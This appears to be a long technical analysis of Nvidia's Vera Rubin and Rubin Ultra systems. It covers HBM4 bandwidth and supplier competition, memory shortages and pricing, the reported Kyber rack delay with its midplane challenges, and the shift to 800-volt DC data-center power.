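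SemiAnalysis gives the same pin speeds for the first announcement and the September 2025 target. Nvidia went well beyond the standard even though one of its directors, Barry Wagner, chaired the JEDEC subcommittee for HBM. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* attributes the January increase to competition from AMD's MI455X.

The formula also explains most of Rubin's gain over Blackwell. Blackwell's eight HBM3E stacks together provide 8 terabytes per second. Each stack has a 1,024-bit connection, so each pin carries about 7.8 Gb/s. Rubin's connection is twice as wide and its pins are 20% faster, which gives 2.4 times the bandwidth.

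Each GPU in the eight-GPU HGX Rubin NVL8 gets only about 16 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. If all eight stacks are active, that is 7.9 Gb/s per pin, almost exactly the standard speed, so Nvidia may be using its slower stacks in this server. But the server's total memory also fell, from 2.3 to 2 terabytes, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, so its GPUs may instead have fewer active stacks.

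### What the higher speed did to qualification

Before Nvidia buys a new kind of HBM in quantity, it qualifies the product by testing whether the stacks run reliably at the required speed and temperature. Stacks from the same production line differ slightly, so fewer of them pass when the required speed is higher.

SK Hynix shipped its first 12-layer HBM4 samples in March 2025, according to James (2025). That same month, Nvidia announced a memory bandwidth target of 13 terabytes per second, which it had raised by 69% by January 2026. Industry sources cited by Wang (2026) in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* said that SK Hynix began mass-production shipments to Nvidia at the end of June 2026. Samsung had already announced the start of volume sales of HBM4 for Vera Rubin with its first-quarter results, according to 박 (2026) in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산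 HBM4도 '불티'*.

This was a reversal, because SK Hynix had led the HBM market until then. Nvidia's higher pin-speed target may have helped Samsung, since a good logic base die makes fast pins easier to achieve. The dates are only weak evidence for this, because a new memory generation can take more than a year to go from first samples to volume production anyway.

Nvidia's cut from 10.7 to 9.4 Gb/s should let more stacks pass. Press reports described the cut as a way to relieve the supply chain, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). That is compatible with Nvidia's statement about what the system sustains in volume production, because the speed Nvidia can promise for every rack depends on the stacks it can buy in large numbers.

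### What the two Korean suppliers say

The table contains the companies' own statements, mostly from their earnings calls in late October 2026. The main sources are *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (董, 권 and 박, 2026) and *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026).

| | SK Hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 in the third quarter | Full-scale production and shipments began | Revenue more than tripled from the second quarter |
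| HBM4's share of HBM sales | Will pass HBM3E in the fourth quarter | 60% of revenue in the third quarter |
| Yield (share of working parts) | Above plan for HBM4 | For the base die, among the best its foundry has ever had |
| HBM for 2027 | Prices and volumes agreed | Sold out |
| Long-term memory contracts | 14 customers | 10 customers, with 10 more in talks |
| HBM4E | Samples in the second quarter of 2026 | Samples in May 2026; production from the first half of 2027 |
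| Memory shortage | Until 2030 | Still tight in 2028 |

SK Hynix also says that customers want more than twice what it can supply and that it has effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029. But it counts purchases that customers are still negotiating as sold, and signed contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts usually last five years, set a price range and include deposits, which should discourage customers from backing out.

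Both companies benefit if customers believe that memory will stay scarce, because buyers who fear a shortage sign longer contracts at higher prices. But their forecasts also reflect how long new factories take to build. SK Hynix expects its M15X plant in Cheongju, which it is expanding for HBM4, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. Its next large increase depends on the first factory at its new site in Yongin. According to *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026), the company plans to double its memory capacity over five years, which is growth of only about 15% a year.

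New factories may also add less HBM than their size suggests. Samsung says HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, need larger dies and more layers of metal wiring than earlier generations. Fewer of these larger dies fit on each wafer, and the extra wiring layers make each wafer take longer to produce.

### Who supplies how much of Rubin's memory

Neither company gives its share of Rubin's HBM4 in its statements. Samsung says its share of the whole HBM market had probably caught up with its DRAM share by the third quarter. According to 권 and 박, the research firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung passed SK Hynix in HBM revenue that quarter.

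If Bernstein is right, Samsung must also have earned at least 20% more from HBM4 than SK Hynix did. HBM4 made up 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue but less than half of SK Hynix's, since SK Hynix did not expect HBM4 to overtake HBM3E until the fourth quarter. Samsung may still not have supplied more of Rubin's memory, because other chip designers buy HBM4 too. SK Hynix may also have caught up since then, as its production was growing quickly.

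Micron's role is less clear. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPUs enter production* reported that Nvidia had received HBM4 samples from all the major DRAM makers by the time Rubin first entered production. In July 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race* (Wang, 2026) still described a contest among all three companies. Later reports about Nvidia's changing HBM4 orders concern Samsung and SK Hynix, which suggests that Micron is the smallest of the three suppliers, though its share could still be significant.

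### 576,000 stacks a month

A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack needs 576 HBM4 stacks, eight for each of its 72 GPUs. At 1,000 racks a month, roughly the rate Nvidia reported in December, suppliers have to deliver 576,000 stacks a month. Each stack contains 12 memory dies and a base die, so this requires about 6.9 million working memory dies and 576,000 base dies. Actual demand is higher because Nvidia reported more than 1,000 racks a month and also sells Rubin GPUs in smaller servers.

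In August 2026, Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix to supply a larger proportion of Vera Rubin's HBM4 as 8-high stacks, which are shorter and hold less memory. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) attributes the request to heat, packaging yield and the limited supply of memory. On its earnings call, SK Hynix said, without naming the customer, that a buyer who cannot get enough HBM can build more accelerators by putting less memory in each.

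| From 6.9 million memory dies a month | 12-high | 8-high |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks | 576,000 | 864,000 |
| Rubin GPUs | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| NVL72 racks | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Memory per GPU | 288 GB | 192 GB |
| Bandwidth per GPU, at the same pin speed | 19.2 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |

The 50% increase is an upper limit because it would also require 50% more base dies, GPU dies and packaging, any of which could run short. Each GPU would also have less memory for model parameters and key-value caches, so a large model might need more GPUs, or each GPU might serve fewer users.

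Shorter stacks are also easier to make. If each layer had a 99% chance of bonding correctly, 92% of 8-layer stacks would work, compared with 89% of 12-layer ones. Samsung and SK Hynix aim to begin volume shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026).

### HBM4E and Rubin Ultra

Rubin Ultra's planned terabyte of memory consists of sixteen stacks of HBM4E. Each pin needs to run at only 7.8 Gb/s to reach the announced total of 32 terabytes per second, which is slower than Rubin's pins run now. The Next Platform calculated that the memory could in theory provide 64 terabytes per second and suggested that Nvidia was holding it back to limit power and heat. The 32 terabytes per second may also be a cautious early figure, as Rubin's 13 terabytes per second was.

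Nvidia has since been considering less memory for Rubin Ultra. In August 2026, 권 relayed a report by The Information that Nvidia had tested at least three samples with different amounts, including 192 and 256 gigabytes. The candidates included 8-high HBM4E and ordinary HBM4. Nvidia worried that it would not get enough 12-high HBM4E in time, partly because nobody yet knew how well suppliers could make it. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia was moving toward 8-high stacks.

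The sizes in the next table assume 24-gigabit dies for HBM4 and 32-gigabit dies for HBM4E.

| | Per stack | 8 stacks | 16 stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4, 8-high | 24 GB | 192 GB | 384 GB |
| HBM4, 12-high | 36 GB | 288 GB | 576 GB |
| HBM4E, 8-high | 32 GB | 256 GB | 512 GB |
| HBM4E, 12-high | 48 GB | 384 GB | 768 GB |
| HBM4E, 16-high | 64 GB | 512 GB | 1,024 GB |

The reported 192 and 256 gigabytes match eight stacks, rather than sixteen, of 8-high memory. Either Nvidia tested a version with half as many stacks, or the report counted half of a four-die package as one GPU. In the second case, a full package would have 384 or 512 gigabytes, still more than Rubin's 288, and the headline cut of 75% to 81% from the original terabyte would be far too large. The table also suggests that the original plan needed 16-high stacks to reach a terabyte, although 권 describes the stacks in that plan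 as 12-high.

Moving from 12-high HBM4 to 8-high HBM4E reduces a stack's capacity by only 11%, from 36 to 32 gigabytes, because each HBM4E die holds more memory. SK Hynix told analysts that such changes had not altered its forecast of HBM demand.

Samsung seems to be ahead in qualifying HBM4E. Nvidia had its samples by June, according to Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevételt ért el a Samsung 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026) links to an October 7 report that the memory had passed Nvidia's qualification. Three weeks later, Samsung told analysts only that customers had given positive feedback (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속*). Production is due to start in the first half of 2027 and grow in the second half, when Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra, so there is little time to spare.

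### What the shortage does to prices

Bernstein expects the price of HBM4 to triple to $53 per gigabyte and a Vera Rubin rack to reach $9.1 million, according to a headline in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. At that price, the 288 gigabytes in one GPU would cost about $15,000, and the HBM4 in a rack would cost about $1.1 million, or 12% of the rack's price. The price increase would add about $730,000 to the cost of each rack.

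HBM is only part of the extra cost, since each rack can also have up to 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X for its CPUs. SK Hynix's average DRAM price, which includes HBM, rose by nearly 30% in the third quarter of 2026 after a similar increase in the second, for a combined rise of more than 60% in six months.

The wider shortage raises HBM prices because HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factories. In October, SK Hynix said that its 2027 HBM prices would significantly narrow the gap in profitability between the two (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). Ordinary DRAM must have been more profitable, since the company was describing the effect of higher HBM4 prices. Nvidia therefore has to pay enough to keep memory makers from using more of their capacity to make DRAM for servers and phones.

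Vera Rubin's HBM4 is a small part of the memory business by value. At $53 per gigabyte, 1,000 racks a month would need about $3.3 billion of it per quarter. That is roughly 2% of the combined total of Samsung's memory revenue and SK Hynix's total revenue in the third quarter, which was about $184 billion. Nvidia can probably afford to outbid many other buyers, but paying more would not quickly add stacking capacity or free memory that suppliers have already promised to someone else.

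Nvidia has tried to secure its supply through a $500 billion partnership with SK Group, SK Hynix's parent, that includes joint development of several HBM4 and HBM4E configurations. It also seems likely to pass some of the cost on to customers, since Shilov reports that rising costs led it to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027. AMD faces the same problem. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the company could adjust the memory on its chips where more capacity would not justify the cost, according to *HBM 공급난에 엔비디아·AMD 사양 조정…삼성·SK 몸값 더 오르나* (권, 2026).

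## What are Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack, and are they late?

Rubin Ultra is the GPU that Nvidia plans to release in the second half of 2027, and Kyber is the rack it designed to hold 144 of them. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed to 2028 and that Nvidia had replaced the planned Rubin Ultra with a version half its size. Nvidia says its roadmap has not changed, and the dispute was unresolved in early December. A Kyber delay would not necessarily delay Rubin Ultra, because Nvidia also plans to sell the GPU in Oberon racks.

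### Rubin Ultra as announced

The announced Rubin Ultra package has four large dies, a peak rate of 100 petaflops in FP4, and a terabyte of HBM4E. Rubin has two dies, 50 petaflops and 288 gigabytes of HBM4. Both designs peak at 25 petaflops per die, so Rubin Ultra's higher speed comes entirely from the extra dies. Memory per die, however, rises from 144 to about 250 gigabytes.

Putting four dies in one package instead of two lets all four exchange data over very short connections, which use less power than NVLink. It also doubles the silicon in a rack with a fixed number of sockets. But a mistake in assembly can waste four dies and sixteen memory stacks instead of two and eight.

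### How Kyber connects 144 GPUs

Copper can carry signals at NVLink speeds only a short distance, so connecting more GPUs with copper requires placing them closer together. A Kyber rack holds twice as many GPUs as an Oberon rack. In the version Nvidia showed in March 2026, Patel and colleagues counted 36 upright compute blades, each with four GPUs and two Vera CPUs, the same numbers as in a Vera Rubin tray. The rack therefore has 72 CPUs, half as many as the 2025 prototype.

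Behind the compute blades are 12 switch blades with six NVLink 7 switches each, for a total of 72. Two midplanes connect the two sets of blades, one for each compartment of 72 GPUs. Each GPU can send 14.4 terabits per second over NVLink, and each switch can handle 28.8, so the totals match:

144 GPUs × 14.4 Tb/s = 2,073.6 Tb/s

72 switches × 28.8 Tb/s = 2,073.6 Tb/s

They match because every GPU has a direct connection to every switch. Each GPU has 72 lanes of 200 gigabits per second, one for each switch, and each switch has 144 lanes, one for each GPU, so data can get from any GPU to any other through a single switch. The rack has 144 × 72 = 10,368 lanes, half on each midplane.

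These speeds are for one direction. Counting both directions, as Nvidia usually does, a Rubin Ultra package gets 3.6 terabytes per second, the same as Nvidia planned for Rubin before it lowered that chip's figure to 3. Rubin Ultra's four dies would share this bandwidth, so each would get 0.9 terabytes per second, half of the 1.8 planned for each Rubin die. Patel and colleagues found this hard to believe. The evidence from suppliers suggested that the new switch is no faster than the NVLink 6 switch, but they suspected that it has twice the bandwidth and twice the lanes of the NVLink 6 switch.

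The number of lanes per switch limits the size of the domain. With 144 lanes, a 145th GPU would have nowhere to connect. Suppliers have explored an "NVL288", which would join two adjacent Kyber racks with copper, but Nvidia has not announced it. It would need switches with more lanes, or a network in which some GPUs share links.

Kyber also uses some cables. Inside each switch blade, copper "flyover" cables run from the switches to the connectors at the blade's edge, because the distance is too long for traces (the flat copper lines on a circuit board). Nvidia was telling suppliers to prepare for co-packaged copper, in which the cables attach directly to the chip package and the signal loses less strength. These details come from prototypes built for Rubin. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to redo the design for Rubin Ultra.

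### Why the midplane is hard to make

Each midplane carries 5,184 lanes, and each lane is a pair of traces. The lanes from one GPU go to 72 switches, so they have to cross the lanes from other GPUs. Traces can cross only if they are on different layers, so the board needs many layers.

The board has 78 layers, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*. The manufacturer makes three 26-layer boards and presses them together. The traces and the gaps between them are at most 25 micrometers wide, about a third the width of a human hair. These numbers come from an unnamed technical analysis, so they are less certain than the wiring figures. If half of the layers carry signals and half shield them, each signal layer has to fit about 130 pairs.

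At these speeds, the insulation in an ordinary circuit board absorbs too much of the signal, so the reported design uses quartz cloth and PTFE (the plastic in nonstick pans), which absorb less. But PTFE is soft and bonds poorly, which makes a thick board harder to press and drill. Narrow traces also weaken the signal by adding resistance, so the 25-micrometer figure may apply only to the most crowded parts of the board.

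Kyber's lanes are especially sensitive to loss because each pair carries data in both directions at once. The chip at each end has to subtract its own strong outgoing signal to detect the weak incoming one. Any reflection from an imperfect hole or connector makes this harder.

With so many layers, even a low defect rate per layer ruins many boards. If each layer had a 99% chance of being good, only 46% of 78-layer boards would work. Testing the three thinner boards first would reduce the waste, but a misalignment in the final pressing could still ruin all of them. Replacing a faulty midplane would also interrupt all 72 GPUs connected to it, whereas a technician can replace a single faulty cable.

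Nvidia accepts these difficulties because cables would be worse at this density. 龙 cites an estimate that wiring a 144-GPU rack would take more than 20,000 cables, adding over 30% to the rack's weight and weakening the signals. That cable count is about twice the number of lanes, so it may assume a separate cable for each direction.

### The reported delay

In six posts on X on July 6, 2026, SemiAnalysis said that problems with the midplane had delayed Kyber by more than twelve months, to 2028. Nvidia originally planned to launch the rack with Rubin Ultra in 2027, according to TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026), which cites CNBC. A delay that long from the second half of 2027 would push Kyber to the second half of 2028, the year Nvidia plans to release Feynman. Rubin Ultra might therefore have little or no time in Kyber racks before its successor arrives.

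Nvidia had also been working on a design that avoided the midplane, the NVL72x2, which would have put two Oberon racks back to back and joined them with copper NVLink cables. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia canceled it because cloud companies strongly objected to the unusual design and the extra work of operating it. Technicians normally need access to the back of an Oberon rack, where the NVLink cables are, so this layout would presumably have made repairs difficult.

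The remaining way to build a larger domain is the eight-rack optical system, which SemiAnalysis expected to ship late or only in small numbers. In James's account, this left Nvidia without a proven way to take Rubin Ultra beyond a single Oberon rack.

SemiAnalysis also said that Nvidia had canceled the four-die Rubin Ultra and kept only a two-die version with about half the performance. That would cut it from 100 petaflops to about 50, the same as Rubin, so its main advantage might be faster memory. Canceling the four-die version would change the roadmap more than a late rack would. The midplane can't be the reason, because a four-die package could also go into Oberon racks. Chinese media were already discussing the cancellation on June 30, a week before the posts about Kyber.

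### Nvidia's denial and the evidence since

Nvidia denied the delay almost immediately and said its product roadmap had not changed. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026), published by the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes, reported that supply-chain sources expected little effect on Nvidia's chip roadmap or on server supply. The sources could expect a small effect even if Kyber were a year late, so their view is consistent with SemiAnalysis's.

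On July 15, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin, and Nvidia called its roadmap "intact". *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) points out that Huang did not address the Kyber reports. In November, Kress said in Nvidia's results that "our roadmap is on track", without mentioning Kyber or the number of dies in Rubin Ultra.

These statements could hold even if Kyber is delayed. The March 2026 roadmap lists both Oberon and Kyber for Rubin Ultra, so Nvidia could release the chip on time in Oberon racks and still describe the roadmap as on track. It could also deliver a few Kyber racks in 2027 and large numbers in 2028, in which case both sides could say they had been right.

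SemiAnalysis was more specific, naming the part that was causing the delay and the reason customers rejected the alternative. It had also been right that Rubin's memory would miss Nvidia's speed target.

Nvidia reportedly tested Rubin Ultra with 192 and 256 gigabytes of memory, sizes that also fit a smaller package. A two-die version would probably have eight memory stacks, as Rubin does, and both sizes match eight stacks better than sixteen. The evidence is indirect because Nvidia may test versions it never sells, and the sizes may refer to half of a package.

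The case for a delay still depends on anonymous sources, and SemiAnalysis, which sells supply-chain research, benefits from attention to its scoops. Nvidia's suppliers also had more than a year to fix the midplane before the end of 2027. Even so, the two-die version looks more likely than the four-die one, and Kyber racks seem unlikely to ship in large numbers before 2028. Rubin Ultra could well arrive in 2027, since Nvidia's suppliers already know how to build the Oberon rack.

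The next GTC, in March 2027, should make it clearer whether Kyber will ship in volume that year. For that to happen, customers and server makers would need delivery dates by then. Another prototype on stage would be much weaker evidence than those dates, since Nvidia has already shown Kyber at two conferences.

### What a delay would change

Without Kyber, Rubin Ultra would mainly have a smaller NVLink domain. The table shows the combined effect of this and the reported change to the package, assuming 50 petaflops per package for the two-die versions.

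| System | GPU packages | Dies | FP4, inference | Racks needed for 576 dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber, four-die (announced) | 144 | 576 | 14.4 exaflops | 1 |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber, two-die | 144 | 288 | 7.2 exaflops | 2 |
| Rubin Ultra in Oberon, four-die | 72 | 288 | 7.2 exaflops | 2 |
| Rubin Ultra in Oberon, two-die | 72 | 144 | 3.6 exaflops | 4 |
| Vera Rubin in Oberon (shipping) | 72 | 144 | 3.6 exaflops | 4 |

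If SemiAnalysis is right about both the rack and the package, the 2027 rack would have a quarter of its announced computing speed, making it no faster than Vera Rubin is now. ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026) describes Kyber as four times as fast as a Blackwell NVL72 rack. The announced figures suggest the comparison should be with Vera Rubin, since Kyber's 14.4 is four times Vera Rubin's 3.6.

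A smaller domain matters most to operators who want fast answers from very large models. For example, a model with 10 trillion FP4 parameters takes up 5 terabytes. If it has enough users to keep all its experts busy, and each GPU reads its share at 19.2 terabytes per second, 72 GPUs need 3.6 milliseconds to read the whole model and 144 need 1.8. The larger domain can therefore produce each token sooner, as long as communication does not use up the time saved.

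An operator who cares mainly about total output loses less. Two 72-GPU racks can each run a copy of the model and serve half the users. The second copy takes up another 5 terabytes of memory that could have held key-value caches, but the GPUs do about as much useful work. For training, the loss is somewhere in between. Engineers already split large training runs across many racks, but smaller domains would push more traffic onto the slower network between racks.

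Competitors could also benefit. SemiAnalysis argued that AMD's MI500X or Google's TPUv8i Broadfly might overtake Rubin Ultra in the number of chips that can work as one machine. Nvidia would then have to win customers on other grounds, such as software, price or availability.

Nvidia could still sell as many dies, because that number depends mainly on wafers, HBM and packaging, and the midplane uses none of these. SemiAnalysis itself expected Nvidia to make up for the missing Kyber racks by selling many more Oberon racks. Four Oberon racks with two-die packages hold the same 576 dies as one Kyber rack. Nvidia's suppliers already build more than 1,000 Oberon racks a month for Vera Rubin.

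Replacing one Kyber rack with four Oberon racks would take 144 CPUs instead of 72, at the usual ratio of one Vera CPU for every two GPU packages. It would also take more floor space and probably more network cards. Parts other than GPUs could therefore run short if Nvidia had to replace Kyber on a large scale.

Nvidia's financial forecast shows no sign of lost sales. In November, the company raised its expected growth for fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027, from 70% to about 75%, according to Kerravala. Part of that growth may come from higher prices rather than more chips.

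Customers who have already designed buildings for Kyber's heavier power load and new 800-volt supply have the most to lose. They may have to adapt those buildings for Oberon racks or leave space empty until Kyber arrives.

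## Why do these racks need 800-volt direct current?

The racks that Nvidia ships today do not need 800-volt direct current (DC). Vera Rubin runs on the alternating current (AC) that data centers already distribute, with 800-volt DC as an option. Kyber is the first rack that Nvidia designed around 800-volt DC, because its 144 large GPU packages need more current than copper can easily carry at 54 volts.

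### Power per rack

Today's racks send power to their trays at 54 volts DC through busbars, which are thick copper bars. The current depends on the power and the voltage:

current = power ÷ voltage

The table shows how much current a single supply for the whole rack would carry.

| Rack | Power | Current at 54 V | Current at 800 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper servers | About 40 kW | 740 A | 50 A |
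| GB200 NVL72 | About 120 kW | 2,200 A | 150 A |
| GB300 NVL72 | About 150 kW | 2,800 A | 190 A |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | About 225 kW | 4,200 A | 280 A |
| Kyber, as announced | 600 kW | 11,100 A | 750 A |
| Nvidia's design target | 1,000 kW | 18,500 A | 1,250 A |

The first two power figures come from Borecraft's *Why 600kW GPU racks force the 800VDC power transition* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance. They roughly match Nvidia's statement that power per rack rose 3.4-fold from Hopper to Blackwell. The GB300 and Vera Rubin figures come from the research firm TrendForce, whose *NVIDIA’s 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026) puts a Rubin Ultra rack at about 660 kilowatts, 10% more than Huang announced.

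Copper wastes some of the power as heat, and the loss grows with the square of the current:

heat = current² × resistance

Raising the voltage from 54 to 800 divides the current by 14.8, so the same busbar would lose about 1/220 as much power. Engineers would use most of that gain to make the copper thinner. A bar with one-fifteenth the cross-section has 15 times the resistance but would still lose only about one-fifteenth as much power as the original did at 54 volts.

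In a May 2025 post, Nvidia estimated that a one-megawatt rack would need up to 200 kilograms of copper busbar at 54 volts. Its power supplies would take up 64 rack units of height, leaving no room for computers. The busbars of a one-gigawatt data center would need 200 metric tons of copper. The post originally gave this figure as half a million tons, but Nvidia has since corrected it.

Nvidia also wrote then that 54 volts begins to reach its physical limits above 200 kilowatts per rack. It has since found ways to exceed that. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, gives a maximum of 330 kilowatts for the power equipment in Vera Rubin racks and 570 kilowatts for a later, fully liquid-cooled version. Both still use 54 volts inside the rack. These are capacity limits, so they do not contradict TrendForce's lower figure for what Vera Rubin draws. At 600 kilowatts,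 Kyber is only slightly above the new limit, so the case for 800 volts is much stronger at one megawatt.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a data center as AC at a medium voltage, such as 35,000 volts, but chips need DC at less than one volt. Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* compares today's chain of conversions with the planned one.

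| | Today | Full 800-volt design |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the building | A transformer lowers the voltage to 415 or 480 V AC | One large converter produces 800 V DC |
| Backup power | An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) converts AC to DC and back to AC | Batteries connect to the DC supply |
| Across the hall | AC panels and overhead conductors | DC overhead conductors |
| Entering the rack | Power supplies convert AC to 54 V DC | No conversion |
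| On the tray | Converters lower 54 V in steps | A converter lowers 800 V to 12 V next to the GPU |
| At the chip | Final step to below 1 V | Final step to below 1 V |

The new design removes the UPS's two conversions and the rack's AC-to-DC conversion, and it combines the transformer and the remaining AC-to-DC conversion in one machine. The blade design is less settled. In *Inside the 800VDC Revolution*, a SemiAnalysis report, Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang (2026) expect Kyber's blades to convert 800 volts to about 50 volts first, because converting directly to a much lower voltage is hard to do safely in such a small space.

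### How much power it saves

In 2025, Nvidia claimed up to 5% better efficiency from the grid to the chip, 45% less copper, up to 70% lower maintenance costs and up to 30% lower total cost of ownership. The copper figure is based on replacing 415 volts AC with 800 volts DC in the building's wiring, where the voltage rises much less than it does inside the rack. Nvidia said in May that the same conductors could carry 85% more power, which is consistent with a 45% copper saving, but by October it was claiming 157% more power.

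The maintenance claim is based on having fewer power supplies to replace. It is a projection, since Huntington and Tu list a full study of cost and reliability as future work. The wording on Nvidia's current product page is also more cautious, stating that savings in copper and conversion equipment depend on the facility's design.

Most of the outside estimates also come from models. Bontigui and colleagues estimate efficiency at each stage of the transition, and their dates are forecasts from May 2026.

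| Stage | Expected | Efficiency, grid to chip |
|---|---|---|
| AC to the rack | Today | 82.0% |
| 800 V from a converter rack in the same row | 2026–2027 | 83.7% |
| Racks that need 800 V, no central UPS | 2027–2028 | 86.5% |
| One 800 V supply for the whole hall | Late 2028–2029 | 86.9% |
| Direct conversion from medium voltage | After 2029 | 87.4% |

The total gain of 5.4 percentage points supports Nvidia's claim. But about half of it comes in the third row, mainly from removing the UPS, which does not require 800 volts. Google and Meta already avoid a central UPS in AC data centers by putting batteries in the racks.

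The energy research firm Enverus expects a much larger efficiency gain, from 79.8% to 93.8%, according to Nexithon Technologies' *79.8% to 93.8%* (2026). Its model probably leaves out the final conversion beside the chip, which loses 8% in Bontigui and colleagues' model. Without that step, efficiency in Bontigui and colleagues' model would rise from 89.1% to 95.0%. The two models' estimates are then close for the 800-volt design and differ mainly for today's data centers. On Bontigui and colleagues' figures, the 800-volt design could let a site with a fixed grid connection run about 7% more computing equipment, before counting cooling.

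Actual efficiency measurements exist for single components. Researchers at ETH Zurich measured 98% efficiency in a 400-kilowatt prototype that converts 13,200 volts AC directly to 800 volts DC. They also found that a conventional transformer with a modern rectifier, which turns AC into DC, can be just as efficient. In *800 V HVDC for AI data centers*, the chipmaker STMicroelectronics reports a peak of 96.5% for a board that lowers 800 volts to 6. Peak figures can mislead, as POWER Magazine's *Why Flat Performance Matters More Than Peak Efficiency in Data Center Design* (2026) warns, and AI racks rarely run at a constant load.

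### Arcs, safety rules and new parts

When someone unplugs a live cable, the current can jump the gap as an arc, a stream of extremely hot gas. AC drops to zero 100 or 120 times per second, which gives the arc a chance to go out, but DC never does, so an arc can keep burning.

Nvidia's solution for the rack is a connector similar to those used to charge electric cars. The cable stays dead until the plug locks into place, and a switch upstream cuts the power before the plug can come out. Conventional breakers can take about 20 milliseconds to interrupt a short circuit. Solid-state breakers use semiconductors to stop the current in less than one millisecond, without opening a gap where an arc could form. Nvidia expects to start with conventional breakers because solid-state ones still face problems with certification, supply and cost. DC has one safety advantage, because the converters feeding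 it can limit the current in a fault.

American safety rules do not fully cover these systems yet. The National Electrical Code, which most states and cities adopt as law, is due to add 800-volt DC in its 2029 edition. Bontigui and colleagues expect that edition to be incomplete, with full coverage coming in 2032 or 2035. Until then, operators need local inspectors to approve each site. That is manageable for a company like Google, which has its own code specialists, but harder for a small data-center company. The industry also has not agreed on how to ground an 800-volt system, which affects how many protective devices it needs and which companies' equipment will work together.

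Maintenance will also be more dangerous. A technician can replace a tray at 48 volts with little protection, but many similar jobs at 800 volts would probably require insulated gloves, a face shield and special training. Batteries and capacitors can hold a dangerous charge even after the power is off. Qualified technicians are already scarce. In October 2026, the chairman of Delta Electronics, a Taiwanese maker of power equipment, said that shortages of power and of high-voltage DC technicians were slowing construction in the United States (Tu, 2026, *Power shortages slow AI data-center builds as Delta expands HVDC, SOFC*).

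Semiconductors are another constraint. Converting medium voltage directly to 800 volts takes silicon carbide parts that can withstand 3,300 volts or more, and manufacturers make few of these. Gallium nitride, the other main material for fast and efficient converters, handles only about 650 volts, so it suits only later stages.

### Smoothing the load

During training, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then exchange results together. Nvidia says a rack's power can swing between 30% and 100% of its maximum within milliseconds. Across a large site, these swings can add up to hundreds of megawatts, enough to disturb the grid.

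The higher voltage makes energy storage easier to add, although Nvidia acknowledges that it does not solve this problem. Batteries and capacitors supply DC, so they can connect to a DC supply without converting their output to AC. Nvidia plans to put capacitors near the racks for swings that last up to a few seconds, and large batteries at the grid connection for slower changes.

The first 800-volt equipment stores very little energy for smoothing power demand. Each 18.3-kilowatt power supply holds 1,200 joules, enough to maintain full output for 66 milliseconds. That can smooth over a brief pause between calculations but can't cover a power cut. Customers can add battery units that supply 80 kilowatts for one minute.

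### Putting 800 volts into existing buildings

Nvidia's plan lets operators move the conversion from AC to DC out of the row in stages. Huntington and Tu give these sizes and dates:

| Equipment | Location | Capacity | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power rack | Next to the compute racks | About 660 kW | Production in Q3 2026 |
| Power center | End of a row | Up to 2 MW | As soon as Q3 2027 |
| Power block | One for a large group of rows | About 4.8 MW | Later |
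| Power block with direct conversion from 34,500 V | Same | About 10 MW or more | Toward 2029 |

A power rack takes ordinary AC from the building and supplies 800 volts DC to the racks beside it. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* says this requires no changes to the building's electrical system, but the white paper warns that operators may have to check whether each row has enough AC capacity. Running the last few meters of cable at a higher voltage does not make 660 kilowatts available in one place in a hall built for 40-kilowatt racks.

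Power racks also take up floor space, and each needs 12 to 24 heavy AC cables. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a power rack costs $400,000 to $500,000, about ten times as much as standard AC equipment, and that power racks add roughly $500,000 per megawatt. With Vera Rubin, the compute rack has to convert the 800 volts back down to 54, so efficiency barely improves. On their figures, each megawatt of racks would save about 23 kilowatts, worth $16,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the equipment would take about 30 years to pay for itself.

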